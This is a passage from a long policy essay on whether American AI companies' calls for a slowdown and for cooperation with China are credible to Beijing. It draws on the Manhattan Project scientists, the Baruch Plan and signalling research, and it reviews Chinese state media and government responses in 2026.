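OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. A company that needs as much capital as OpenAI gives something up by waiting, and Karpf criticised Amodei for not being worried enough to do the same. Outsiders can verify that OpenAI has not listed its shares but not why, since companies also postpone share sales because of weak markets or disappointing results. The decision covers only the rest of the year, so OpenAI can let it expire without reversing it.

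The delay may even leave Beijing knowing less, because OpenAI has not had to publish anything comparable to Anthropic's filing. That filing gave foreign governments figures on Anthropic's spending commitments and a frank account of its business risks.

Chatbot subscribers also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. American law lets successful plaintiffs in such cases collect three times their losses, so calling for a slowdown could now cost the companies money.

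The companies did not choose to be sued, and an unexpected lawsuit is weak evidence of their leaders' sincerity. But the leaders had some warning. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, so he knew there was a legal risk. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, which suggests he either accepted the risk or thought it was small. Their statements after 18 September are slightly better evidence of sincerity than the earlier ones, because by then both men knew they might have to defend them in court.

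The companies cannot withdraw the lawsuit, though they could settle it or persuade a judge to dismiss it. If it goes ahead, the plaintiffs may obtain internal messages about pacing, and some could become public. A foreign government would learn much more from these messages than from the complaint. But the alleged agreement was among American companies, so the messages might not mention China.

### The charge that Anthropic is racing

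Anthropic kept releasing models while it asked for a slower pace. METR published its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and White broadly accepted this estimate in the letter. An assessment made in October shows how fast the company was moving when Amodei wrote the essay, but it is too early to show whether the essay changed anything.

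On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the pause commitments Anthropic had dropped in February. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web. More than a thousand people had signed within a week.

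Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy in his November essay. He says the company is trying to show that careful development can succeed commercially, so that competitors copy it, rather than rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says other companies adopt a safety practice once they learn that they are losing job candidates for lack of it. But he concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz, who considers Anthropic's safety standards inadequate, replies that the strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well.

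The concession matters more to Beijing than the defence. Anthropic can be sincere about safety and still have a reason to stay ahead, and every month it stays ahead puts pressure on Chinese developers. The statement's signatories were also judging whether Anthropic is safe, which is different from whether it would accept limits alongside China.

### Rating the acts

Developers gave up the most for steps aimed mainly at Americans. Embedded evaluators may reassure Congress, and a postponed share sale may reassure the public, but neither gives China a role or a way to check anything. Developers gave up very little for the steps that did involve Chinese experts or companies. No American developer has yet made a sacrifice for cooperation that was large, visible to the Chinese government and directly concerned with China. The ratings in the table are rough judgements.

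| Act | Cost to the company | Visibility to a foreign government | Relevance to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, 2023 | Low | High for those briefed by participants, low for others | High |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Low unless a threshold stops a model | Medium: published policies, no inspection | Medium: three Chinese signatories |
| Anthropic drops its pause commitments, February 2026 | None: it avoids a possible future cost | High | Medium: weakens trust in its promises |
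| Singapore exchange, May 2026 | Very low | High | High |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Medium | Low: conclusions without most of the key evidence | Low |
| Anthropic's later voluntary steps | Unclear | Low | Low |
| OpenAI postpones its share sale | Unclear, possibly high | High for the decision, low for the reason | Very low |
| Supporting a slowdown after the antitrust suit | Unclear, possibly high | High | Low |

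## Nuclear scientists who built the bomb and argued for its control

The Manhattan Project was the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. From 1944 onwards, several of its scientists worked on a dangerous technology for one country while asking it to share control with a rival, as AI developers do today. Historians can now read many of the private papers on both sides and compare what the scientists wanted with what Soviet leaders were planning. Nobody outside Beijing can yet make that comparison for the AI companies and China.

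### Bohr, Franck and Szilard

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the British team working on the bomb. According to *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* (Aaserud, 2006), he wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union, then their ally, about the bomb before they used it. He feared that keeping it secret until then would destroy the trust needed to agree on controls after the war.

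Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) includes parts of the memorandum he wrote for President Roosevelt in July 1944. He argued that a permanent threat to everyone's security might outweigh any temporary advantage. He also thought that governments could judge one another's sincerity only once they discussed what each would concede. In a second memorandum, in March 1945, he warned that an Allied offer might look like coercion if it came after the race was well under way.

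Bohr wanted the leading side to make the first move, so in a sense he too favoured negotiating from a lead. But he wanted to negotiate immediately, whereas Anthropic wants to widen America's lead over China and expects talks to go better afterwards.

Bohr met Winston Churchill on 16 May 1944, and the meeting went badly. Afterwards he sent a letter that praised the lead of "the two great free nations" and raised the problem of controlling the weapon (*Bohr Letter to Churchill*, Bohr, 1944). Roosevelt was much warmer in August and promised to discuss the idea with Churchill. The following month the two leaders rejected it and ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians (*The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944). A Soviet physicist's invitation to Bohr had helped make them suspicious, although Bohr had declined it with the help of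 the British secret service.

In June 1945 a committee of seven at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, asked the United States to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make it very hard to persuade other countries that the United States wanted to abolish the weapon.

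The committee also argued that if the government thought international control was unlikely, it should avoid even a demonstration of the bomb, because other countries would start racing in earnest once they knew it worked. Waiting would lengthen the American lead and strengthen the country's position in "any later attempt at international agreement". The committee could therefore oppose using the bomb on Japan whether the government hoped for cooperation or expected a race. It guessed that other countries would need three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

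Four senior scientists, including Arthur Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, advised the government on the same question. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, they wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", but that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems.

In July, Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, made another appeal in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard the full terms of surrender and refused them. Sixty-nine colleagues signed with him. They wrote that the American lead brought with it an "obligation of restraint" but did not propose an international body.

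Truman never saw the petition. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, held it back until August, and an assistant at the War Department then filed it as secret, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Oppenheimer had talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating it at Los Alamos. Officials later drew up lists that labeled the signatories "Important" or "Not Important" and recorded when many of them left their jobs. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, concludes that officials probably used the lists to retaliate. The signatories took a greater risk than most of the AI employees who signed Pacing the Frontier, and they were trying to stop something their government was about to do.

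### Oppenheimer's plan and Baruch's changes

After the war the government asked Oppenheimer for political advice that he and his colleagues had said they were not specially qualified to give. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants to study international control. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, chaired the group, and three other members were executives of New Jersey Bell, Monsanto and General Electric. Oppenheimer, the fifth, supplied much of the technical guidance, including the idea of policing bomb production starting at the uranium mines.

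Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They first considered a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, but unanimously rejected relying on inspection alone. Much of the work on nuclear power is nearly identical to work on bombs, so inspectors would have to judge a country's intentions. A single uranium-separation plant might need 300 inspectors, and inspectors cannot look for a factory whose design they have never heard of. Countries would also have a reason to cheat because they would suspect one another of cheating.

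The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do all the dangerous nuclear work and leave the harmless work to individual countries. Inspectors would no longer have to judge a country's intentions, because any country that ran its own dangerous plant would be breaking the rules. The Authority would spread its plants around the world. If a country seized those on its territory, the others would know at once and have time to respond.

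This was possible because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. The consultants acknowledged that control would be far harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

Their plan was generous in the long run but protected the American lead at first. The United States would reveal its knowledge in stages and could keep making bombs for a time. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a capable rival's five-year programme by up to a year. If the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would be well placed because it had plants on its own soil. The consultants left the timetable to negotiation.

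Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the Authority but added swift and certain punishment for violations, which no country could use its Security Council veto to escape. It also specified that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working and the punishments were in place.

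Baruch wanted to remove the veto because a country might seize a plant and build a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate. But punishing a great power by force would have meant war, whether or not it had a veto. The consultants had relied instead on giving other countries enough warning to act. The Soviet Union also had good reason to expect to be outvoted. When the commission voted on its report in December, ten of the twelve members supported it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

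In *Liminal 1946*, Wellerstein (2013), a historian of nuclear secrecy, writes that Oppenheimer and others deeply resented Baruch's changes to the plan. But Wellerstein thinks many of the changes were astute, because later arms control treaties ran into the same problems of inspection and violation. Baruch's changes made the plan harder for Moscow to accept, but they did not create those problems.

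### The summer of 1946

Five days after Baruch's speech of 14 June, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons first and work out how to enforce the ban afterwards. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to the newspaper report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Only the United States had any bombs. Gromyko said in July that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. The Soviet Union would have kept its veto over those sanctions.

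| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the United States gives up its bombs | Left to negotiation | After controls and penalties are working | Within three months |
| Who prevents cheating | An international authority that runs the dangerous plants | The same authority | Each country, under its own laws |
| What happens to a violator | Other countries get a warning and can respond | Certain punishment, with no veto | National penalties, and possibly sanctions that a great power can veto |

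Each side wanted the other to take the first large risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its mines and factories while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's plan would have the United States destroy its bombs and trust Stalin not to build any. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called the Soviet proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" in a 1946 telegram, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*. He thought Moscow wanted to claim moral leadership and distract attention from inspection.

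On 1 July the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of empty ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to the National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016), the armed services had been planning such tests since the previous autumn, and the Navy wanted to know whether its ships could survive an atomic war. Oppenheimer told Truman that calculations and model tests would give better data.

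Truman had postponed the first test from 15 May because it conflicted with the UN discussions. The delay probably made the conflict worse, because the commission had no plan to consider in May but had two by July, and the explosion came twelve days after Gromyko's reply.

James Conant, a senior scientific adviser, thought the Russians were more likely to agree to controls if the United States stayed strong and kept producing bombs. Simon Alexandrov, who was in charge of uranium for the Soviet bomb project, watched the American bomb tests as one of two official Soviet observers. He told an American scientist that their purpose was "to frighten the Soviets", but that they were not afraid. Although the tests were good evidence of American power, they didn't reliably show whether Washington would give up its bombs, because the Navy had its own reasons for wanting the tests.

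Meanwhile, Congress was making it harder for Americans to share atomic knowledge. The law that Truman signed on 1 August created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, but it also set penalties as severe as death for betraying atomic secrets. Baruch was offering to share those secrets with an international authority once it existed. The two positions were compatible because Congress could change the law after a treaty, but Soviet officials had reason to doubt that it would.

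### What Soviet leaders wanted

David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is a leading history of the Soviet programme, later examined cables that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, exchanged in late 1946. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, he points out that Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Stalin kept negotiating partly to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, and a reasonable-looking alternative helped him do that.

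The cables show that American criticism did affect the Soviet proposals. In October, Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November, Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviets on this point, and proposed permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin approved two days later. But the Soviet bomb programme continued, and its first reactor started up on Christmas Day.

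Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. A memory that old may be unreliable, but Stalin's order of August 1945 supports it.

Bohr's proposal had the best chance of changing Soviet plans, because it came before the crash programme. Stalin already had spies at Los Alamos, so he would have learned less about the bomb than about his allies' willingness to tell him about it, but that willingness might have reduced his distrust. In 1946 the United States could have cancelled the Bikini test or accepted the veto. Either step would have removed a Soviet grievance, but not Stalin's reasons for wanting a bomb. Real controls would also have required opening up a closed society, and even Oppenheimer came to think Stalin would refuse.

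Probably no realistic American offer in 1946 would have stopped the Soviet programme. Wellerstein can imagine a less dangerous Cold War even with Stalin in power, so American behaviour may still have mattered. But America's mixed messages do not deserve most of the blame for the failure of international control. Anyone who uses 1946 as a warning to AI companies has to show that Beijing is more open to an agreement than Stalin was.

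### The hydrogen bomb and the test ban

After the Soviet atomic test of 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Oppenheimer chaired the group, and all eight members at its October meeting opposed a crash programme. They also recommended making more material for ordinary atomic bombs, so they were not asking the United States to disarm.

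Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi suggested inviting other countries to pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, and could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had. The proposal was clever because it required no inspectors in the Soviet Union and left the United States fairly safe if the pledge failed. In January 1950, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet version, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

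Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, publicly opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1950 but then helped build it. The Korean War began that June, and in early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked likely to work. Bethe reasoned that if Americans could build the weapon, Soviet scientists could too. His opposition was sincere, but the Soviet government could not have relied on it, because he stopped acting on it once he feared the Soviets would succeed.

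Teller later became the best-known opponent of a nuclear test ban among scientists. He argued that the United States needed tests to develop bombs with less radioactive fallout, and that the Soviet Union could hide its own tests underground. He also directed the Livermore weapons laboratory from 1958 to 1960, and a ban would have ended much of its work. The laboratory belonged to the government, which shows that an institution without shareholders can still have an interest in continuing a race.

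In the summer of 1958, scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to study whether a test ban could be monitored. After seven weeks they agreed on a network of 160 to 170 monitoring stations on land and about ten ships. They thought that this network, along with inspections at the sites of suspicious underground events, could detect explosions as small as five kilotons, about a third the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

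American underground tests that autumn undermined the agreement by showing that small explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The two governments argued for years about inspections. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering two or three a year, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, so neither side had to admit inspectors.

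The Geneva meeting is an encouraging precedent for technical talks between American and Chinese AI researchers, because scientists from rival countries agreed on much of what instruments could detect. But they had no authority to decide how many foreign inspectors a government should admit or how much cheating it could tolerate.

### How far the comparison holds

The nuclear scientists had much less money at stake than AI executives do. They had no ownership stake in the bomb, and DuPont, which built the Hanford plutonium plant, charged one dollar above its costs. General Electric took over Hanford in September 1946, six months after its vice-president Harry Winne had signed a report recommending international control of such plants. General Electric would have lost a contract under that plan, whereas an AI company that handed its best models to an international body would lose much of its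 business. Defending AI executives by comparing them with Oppenheimer would therefore be misleading, although a company that made such a sacrifice would give better evidence of its sincerity than he could.

But ownership also affects who can keep a promise. The American government owned the bombs and the factories, so Groves could suppress a petition and Truman could ignore his advisers. Baruch, as the government's representative, could offer to give up the bombs. Altman and Amodei cannot commit Washington to anything, but they can slow their own companies' training runs without asking the president. If they compare themselves with scientists who could only give advice, they understate their power.

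The nuclear scientists also worked under greater secrecy. Bohr could not make his argument publicly until after Hiroshima, and his contact with a Soviet colleague made the Allies suspicious of him. AI executives can appeal publicly to Beijing at the United Nations. This makes their messages easier to hear, but outsiders still have trouble checking them because the companies keep much of the technical evidence to themselves.

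The atomic scientists also lobbied for different things than AI companies do. In late 1945 many of them helped defeat a bill the Army favoured, and they backed a freer, civilian-run system. They won civilian control but lost much of the openness they wanted after a Soviet spy ring became public in February 1946. Their main campaign would have loosened their own government's hold on the technology. AI companies ask for cooperation, but they have also asked the government to buy more of their products and build up their infrastructure. Teller's defence of nuclear testing is a closer parallel to that lobbying.

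The nuclear comparison is most useful for thinking about inspection. As with nuclear power and bombs, developers can use much the same chips and training methods for a helpful model and a dangerous one, so an inspector who finds a data centre still has to work out what it is for. An IAEA for AI, which Altman and Hassabis have both suggested, would face the problem that led Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants to reject relying on inspection alone.

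Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, because only a few companies can make them and large data centres are hard to hide. But a country that steals a model can copy it as often as it likes, which it cannot do with uranium. A training run also doesn't shake the ground as a bomb test does. Developers also keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. If they halve the number of chips needed for a dangerous model, the number that inspectors can safely miss also halves, for example from 10,000 to 5,000.

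## Which message Beijing has answered

Historians cannot yet read China's internal papers on AI as they have read Stalin's cables. For now, outsiders have only Beijing's public replies to the American companies, the record of what the two governments did next, and some research on how governments interpret an adversary's intentions.

### How leaders and their advisers read an adversary

In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo drew on British and American archives to trace which evidence political leaders and intelligence services used to assess an adversary's intentions. She studied how Britain viewed Nazi Germany in the 1930s, how the Carter administration viewed the Soviet Union, and how the Reagan administration viewed it under Gorbachev.

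Signalling theory predicts that leaders and intelligence services will concentrate on costly actions. Yarhi-Milo found that both were more selective. Leaders gave most weight to evidence that fitted the theories they already held and to vivid impressions, especially those from meeting the other side in person. Intelligence services concentrated on military capabilities, which they were organised to count.

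Personal impressions were not always a good guide. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain thought he could rely on Hitler's word. Reagan came to trust Gorbachev partly through their summits, while American intelligence analysts kept stressing the size of Soviet forces, and in that case Reagan was closer to the truth.

If Chinese leaders behave the same way, they are unlikely to give much weight to an essay by Amodei. It gives Xi Jinping no personal impression of anyone, and his security services can't measure anything in it, as they can when they count chips or study what a model like Claude Mythos Preview can do to a computer network. However, all three of Yarhi-Milo's cases concern democracies, and a one-party state may handle intelligence differently.

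In "The Price of Peace" (2020), Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun studied how a receiver's existing beliefs affect their response to a costly signal. They ran two survey experiments on American adults, using the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. The participants who became more trusting after a costly signal tended to be those who had needed the least reassurance. The most suspicious participants' trust barely changed, so the signals widened the gap between the two groups.

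This complicates the earlier example of the Chinese official, who raised his estimate that a company would accept limits from 30% to 72% when it admitted inspectors whom China trusted. He assumed that only 10% of unwilling companies would do such a thing. A more suspicious colleague might assume that 50% would, because he takes the inspections for a trick, and his estimate would then rise only to 34%. Both men have seen the same act. (The participants were American members of the public, so the experiments cannot tell us how suspicious real Chinese officials are.)

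### The question the ministry answered

The best test so far is Amodei's essay of September 12, 2026, in which he both called for cooperation with China on pacing and asked for continued chip controls. Two days later, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about the essay.

*外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (Wu and Cao, 2026), a dispatch for the state news agency Xinhua, gave the reporter's question in full. The reporter said that Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and others had called on AI companies to slow the development of frontier technology, and that Amodei had said China "keeping a lead" in AI would create risks for American national security. The reporter then asked for the ministry's comment. The reporter did not mention that Amodei had also asked for China's cooperation. The Chinese wording also implied that China already had the lead, whereas Amodei had described a Chinese lead only as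 a danger to avoid.

The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that all parties should jointly promote AI that is open, inclusive and beneficial to everyone. He said that "spreading various threat narratives" and engaging in confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance and would serve nobody's interests.

It is unclear whether Guo was referring to warnings about China or warnings about AI, and state media described the exchange differently. At 3.36 that afternoon, Yicai's *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026), which relied on the state broadcaster, said the question was about American companies calling Chinese AI a threat. Forty minutes later, Wu (2026), in *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*, carried an earlier Xinhua version that said it was about Altman's and Musk's calls to slow down. Guo was rejecting the race message if the first description is right, but dismissing the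 safety warnings behind the cooperation message if the second is.

The first reading is more likely because the full question ends with the claim about China, and "confrontation" is an odd word for a warning about machines. But nobody had put the offer to Guo, so he could hardly have accepted or refused it. Western reports that Beijing "hit back" at Amodei are accurate about the tone, but they are not evidence that the Chinese government considered and rejected his request for cooperation.

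Guo's answer was also largely a standard one. On 5 June his colleague Mao Ning had called for dialogue and cooperation and said that AI should not become a field of confrontation between major powers (Zhao, 2026, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*). In July Xi told a conference in Shanghai that governing AI should be a global effort, and objected to the "overstretching" of national security (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*). Since Guo was largely repeating the leader's position, we can learn little from his answer about how officials assess the foreign businessman the reporter mentioned.

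### What state media made of the essay

Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper group, wrote much more about Amodei than the ministry did. It is shriller than Chinese diplomats usually are, so its articles show what the authorities are willing to see published, which is not always what they think.

The Global Times' first editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said Amodei's true agenda was to curb China's development, preserve American hegemony and shut China out of AI governance, as quoted in The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial also argued that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", and did not deny that AI is dangerous. That argument is close to Amodei's reason for wanting China included.

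A longer Global Times report the next day did include Amodei's view that global pacing would require cooperation with China. This is the report in which Xiang Ligang called the essay contradictory. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, said in the same report that Amodei wanted more restrictions to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen who had once worked with Amodei, said that presenting AI as a matter of national survival raised a company's valuation.

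By 16 September the paper had extended the charge to the whole American debate. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quoted experts who thought Amodei and the American politicians opposing him shared the aim of containing China. "No company will actually slow down," said Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst. He thought each company wanted the others to slow down while it kept running.

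Two days later, Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) made an argument that resembles signalling theory. It said that if a company truly believed in slowing down, "its behavior would match". The reporters then listed Anthropic's computing deals: $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale, about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX, and more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon. They also cited Anthropic's planned share sale and, against OpenAI, the release of GPT-6 Astra.

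These are indices in Jervis's sense, and it is sensible to examine them, but the conclusion is less secure. The deals, like the spending commitments in Anthropic's share filing, show that the company expects demand, but they don't show how fast it will improve its models. The reporters also quoted David Sacks, the former White House adviser, who had dismissed the slowdown proposal as regulatory capture. He is an odd source to cite against American hegemony, because he had defined victory in AI as the world running on American technology. Quoting him suggests that the paper was looking for criticism it could use as well as for evidence.

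The same article described Amodei's request for cooperation as a plan to bring China under "similar restrictions" on the pace of development. That is a fair description of a mutual limit, but it omits that the restrictions would also apply to American companies.

| Date | Speaker | Response to the race message | Response to the cooperation message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Global Times editorial | Attacked it as containment | Called the safety argument a cover |
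| 14 September | Foreign Ministry | Probably rejected it as a "threat narrative" | Had no question about it; repeated China's general support for joint governance |
| 14 September | Global Times report | Attacked it | Reported it, then quoted an expert who found it contradictory |
| 15 September | Cui Tiankai, former ambassador | None reported | Called for dialogue between the two governments |
| 16 September | Qi in Global Times | Attacked it | Quoted experts who saw a slowdown as pressure on China |
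| 18 September | Global Times investigation | Attacked it | Judged it insincere from the companies' conduct |

State media therefore did notice the cooperation message. They treated it as part of the race message.

In June, after Anthropic published *2028*, Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, responded with *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). The article complained that Anthropic had urged tougher measures "rather than advocating dialogue and cooperation". *2028* had in fact supported safety talks with Chinese experts, but only in principle and in far fewer words than it gave to chips, so it is unsurprising that the article focused on the tougher measures.

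### Chinese support for cooperation

Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, spoke at the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, the day after Guo's press conference. According to ABC News, he said that the two governments should talk more about AI because they increasingly needed to cooperate on it. He holds no office, but a retired ambassador would be unlikely to say this at an official forum if the government objected. He was discussing talks between governments, so his remarks don't fit well as an answer to Amodei.

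In June, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, argued for more cooperation with the United States on AI. The centre has held fourteen rounds of track-two talks with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. Xiao Qian's chapter calls AI safety a subject of cooperation that the two countries should not neglect. Three months later, she told Global Times that Amodei was protecting his market. The two positions are compatible, since a Chinese expert can want a safety agreement with the United States and still distrust the American businessman who proposes one.

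Altman's address to a Beijing conference in June 2023 should have been easier for Beijing to answer than Amodei's essay. The Japan Times reported that he wanted China to play a key role, and he asked for no new controls. The host, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has government backing, so the invitation was itself a mild welcome. No official answer to his offer is known.

China did launch a Global AI Governance Initiative that October, and it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a British summit in November. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists both among its sources. MIRI wants an international halt, so it has good reason to look for encouraging signs. But Britain had invited China to its summit, and nothing connects either step to Altman.

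Support for pacing is harder to find among Chinese developers. Z.ai had signed the Red Lines call in 2025, but none of the September coverage described here names a Chinese company that joined Altman and Musk in backing Amodei. The best-known reaction from inside a Chinese company was the post by Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek. According to Zhang, state-owned Yicai covered the post sympathetically, and comments on Chinese technology forums were overwhelmingly on his side.

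Zhang also writes that Chinese readers have trouble taking Amodei at his word. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul, she explained to a well-travelled Chinese attendee that Amodei thinks AI will make countries powerful, so democracies should lead in it and restrict China's access to chips. The attendee could not believe that this was Amodei's whole reason. Political analysts in Beijing, she writes, study balance sheets and opinion polls for signs of a coordinated plan against China, and often miss both the sincere conviction and the infighting. If she is right, even a costly signal from an American company might sway these analysts as little as such signals swayed the most suspicious participants in the experiments by Kertzer and his colleagues.

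### What the two governments did

While the newspapers were attacking Amodei, Chinese and American officials were preparing for talks on AI, as they had been for months. At their summit in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, Guo said a few days later in The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026). The Tsinghua scholars wrote of restarting such talks because officials had already met once, in Geneva in May 2024.

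On 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay, China's commerce ministry repeated the offer in an angry statement. American security agencies had just accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry rejected the accusation, promised countermeasures if Washington acted on it, and in the same paragraph offered "constructive and professional discussions" on AI. China was already asking for talks when Amodei asked for its cooperation, and it combined its request with a threat, much as he combined his with chip controls.

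At their summit on 24 September, the United States and China agreed to exchange views on "risks and benefits", with the next meeting by November, and to have a separate channel for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

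The American and Chinese accounts agree on the two main items but use different terms for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while Xinhua's brief announcement called it artificial intelligence. The two sides also disagree about the purpose of the talks, which matters more than the label. Chinese officials repeatedly describe such talks as part of the global governance of AI, but Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

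Altman has asked for an international agency since 2023, and on that point he is closer to Beijing than to his own government. If Chinese officials wanted to encourage American companies, OpenAI would have been the obvious one to start with. They may have held back because OpenAI also wants the United States to lead whatever coalition sets the standards.

Bessent said on 11 November that the United States and China would discuss superintelligence at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. No agreement from those talks appears to be public, and even a definition of an incident would have been progress. The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad took effect the same month. Similarly, in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and about two weeks later the United States tightened its chip controls.

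The race message evidently did not prevent the September agreement. Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" less than two weeks before he agreed to the dialogue, and his words matter more to Xi than Amodei's. There is also no sign that the companies' appeals for cooperation led to the agreement, since the leaders had already agreed on the principle in May.

A company's product may have influenced Beijing more than its speeches did. TechCentral noted that the May talks came just as Mythos was exposing serious software weaknesses and forcing banks to make urgent repairs. Officials worried that criminals or terrorists could use such a tool against the financial system, which would hurt both countries. If Mythos did influence Beijing, that would fit Yarhi-Milo's finding that intelligence services focus on capabilities. But the timing is only suggestive, and the two leaders had many other reasons to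 look for something they could agree on.

### Four explanations

One explanation for the hostile replies is that Chinese officials believe the race message and think the cooperation message is a trick. Anthropic has given them grounds by cutting off Chinese-owned customers and lobbying for tighter controls. Bloomberg's reporting that officials privately fear Mythos also fits this explanation. The September agreement is consistent with it too, because a government that expected a race would have more reason to want an incident channel.

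Officials may instead have no firm view of Amodei and find him useful to quote. Global Times does not have to prove that an American executive wants to slow China's progress if he says so himself. The 18 September article moved on from his essay to the success of Chinese open models, which it said accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face. Its readers include foreign companies and governments choosing between American and Chinese AI, and the message that American companies want to shut others out is good advertising for Chinese models. The use of Sacks and the incomplete account of *2028* both favour this explanation, but they do not rule out the first, because people also quote selectively to support what they believe.

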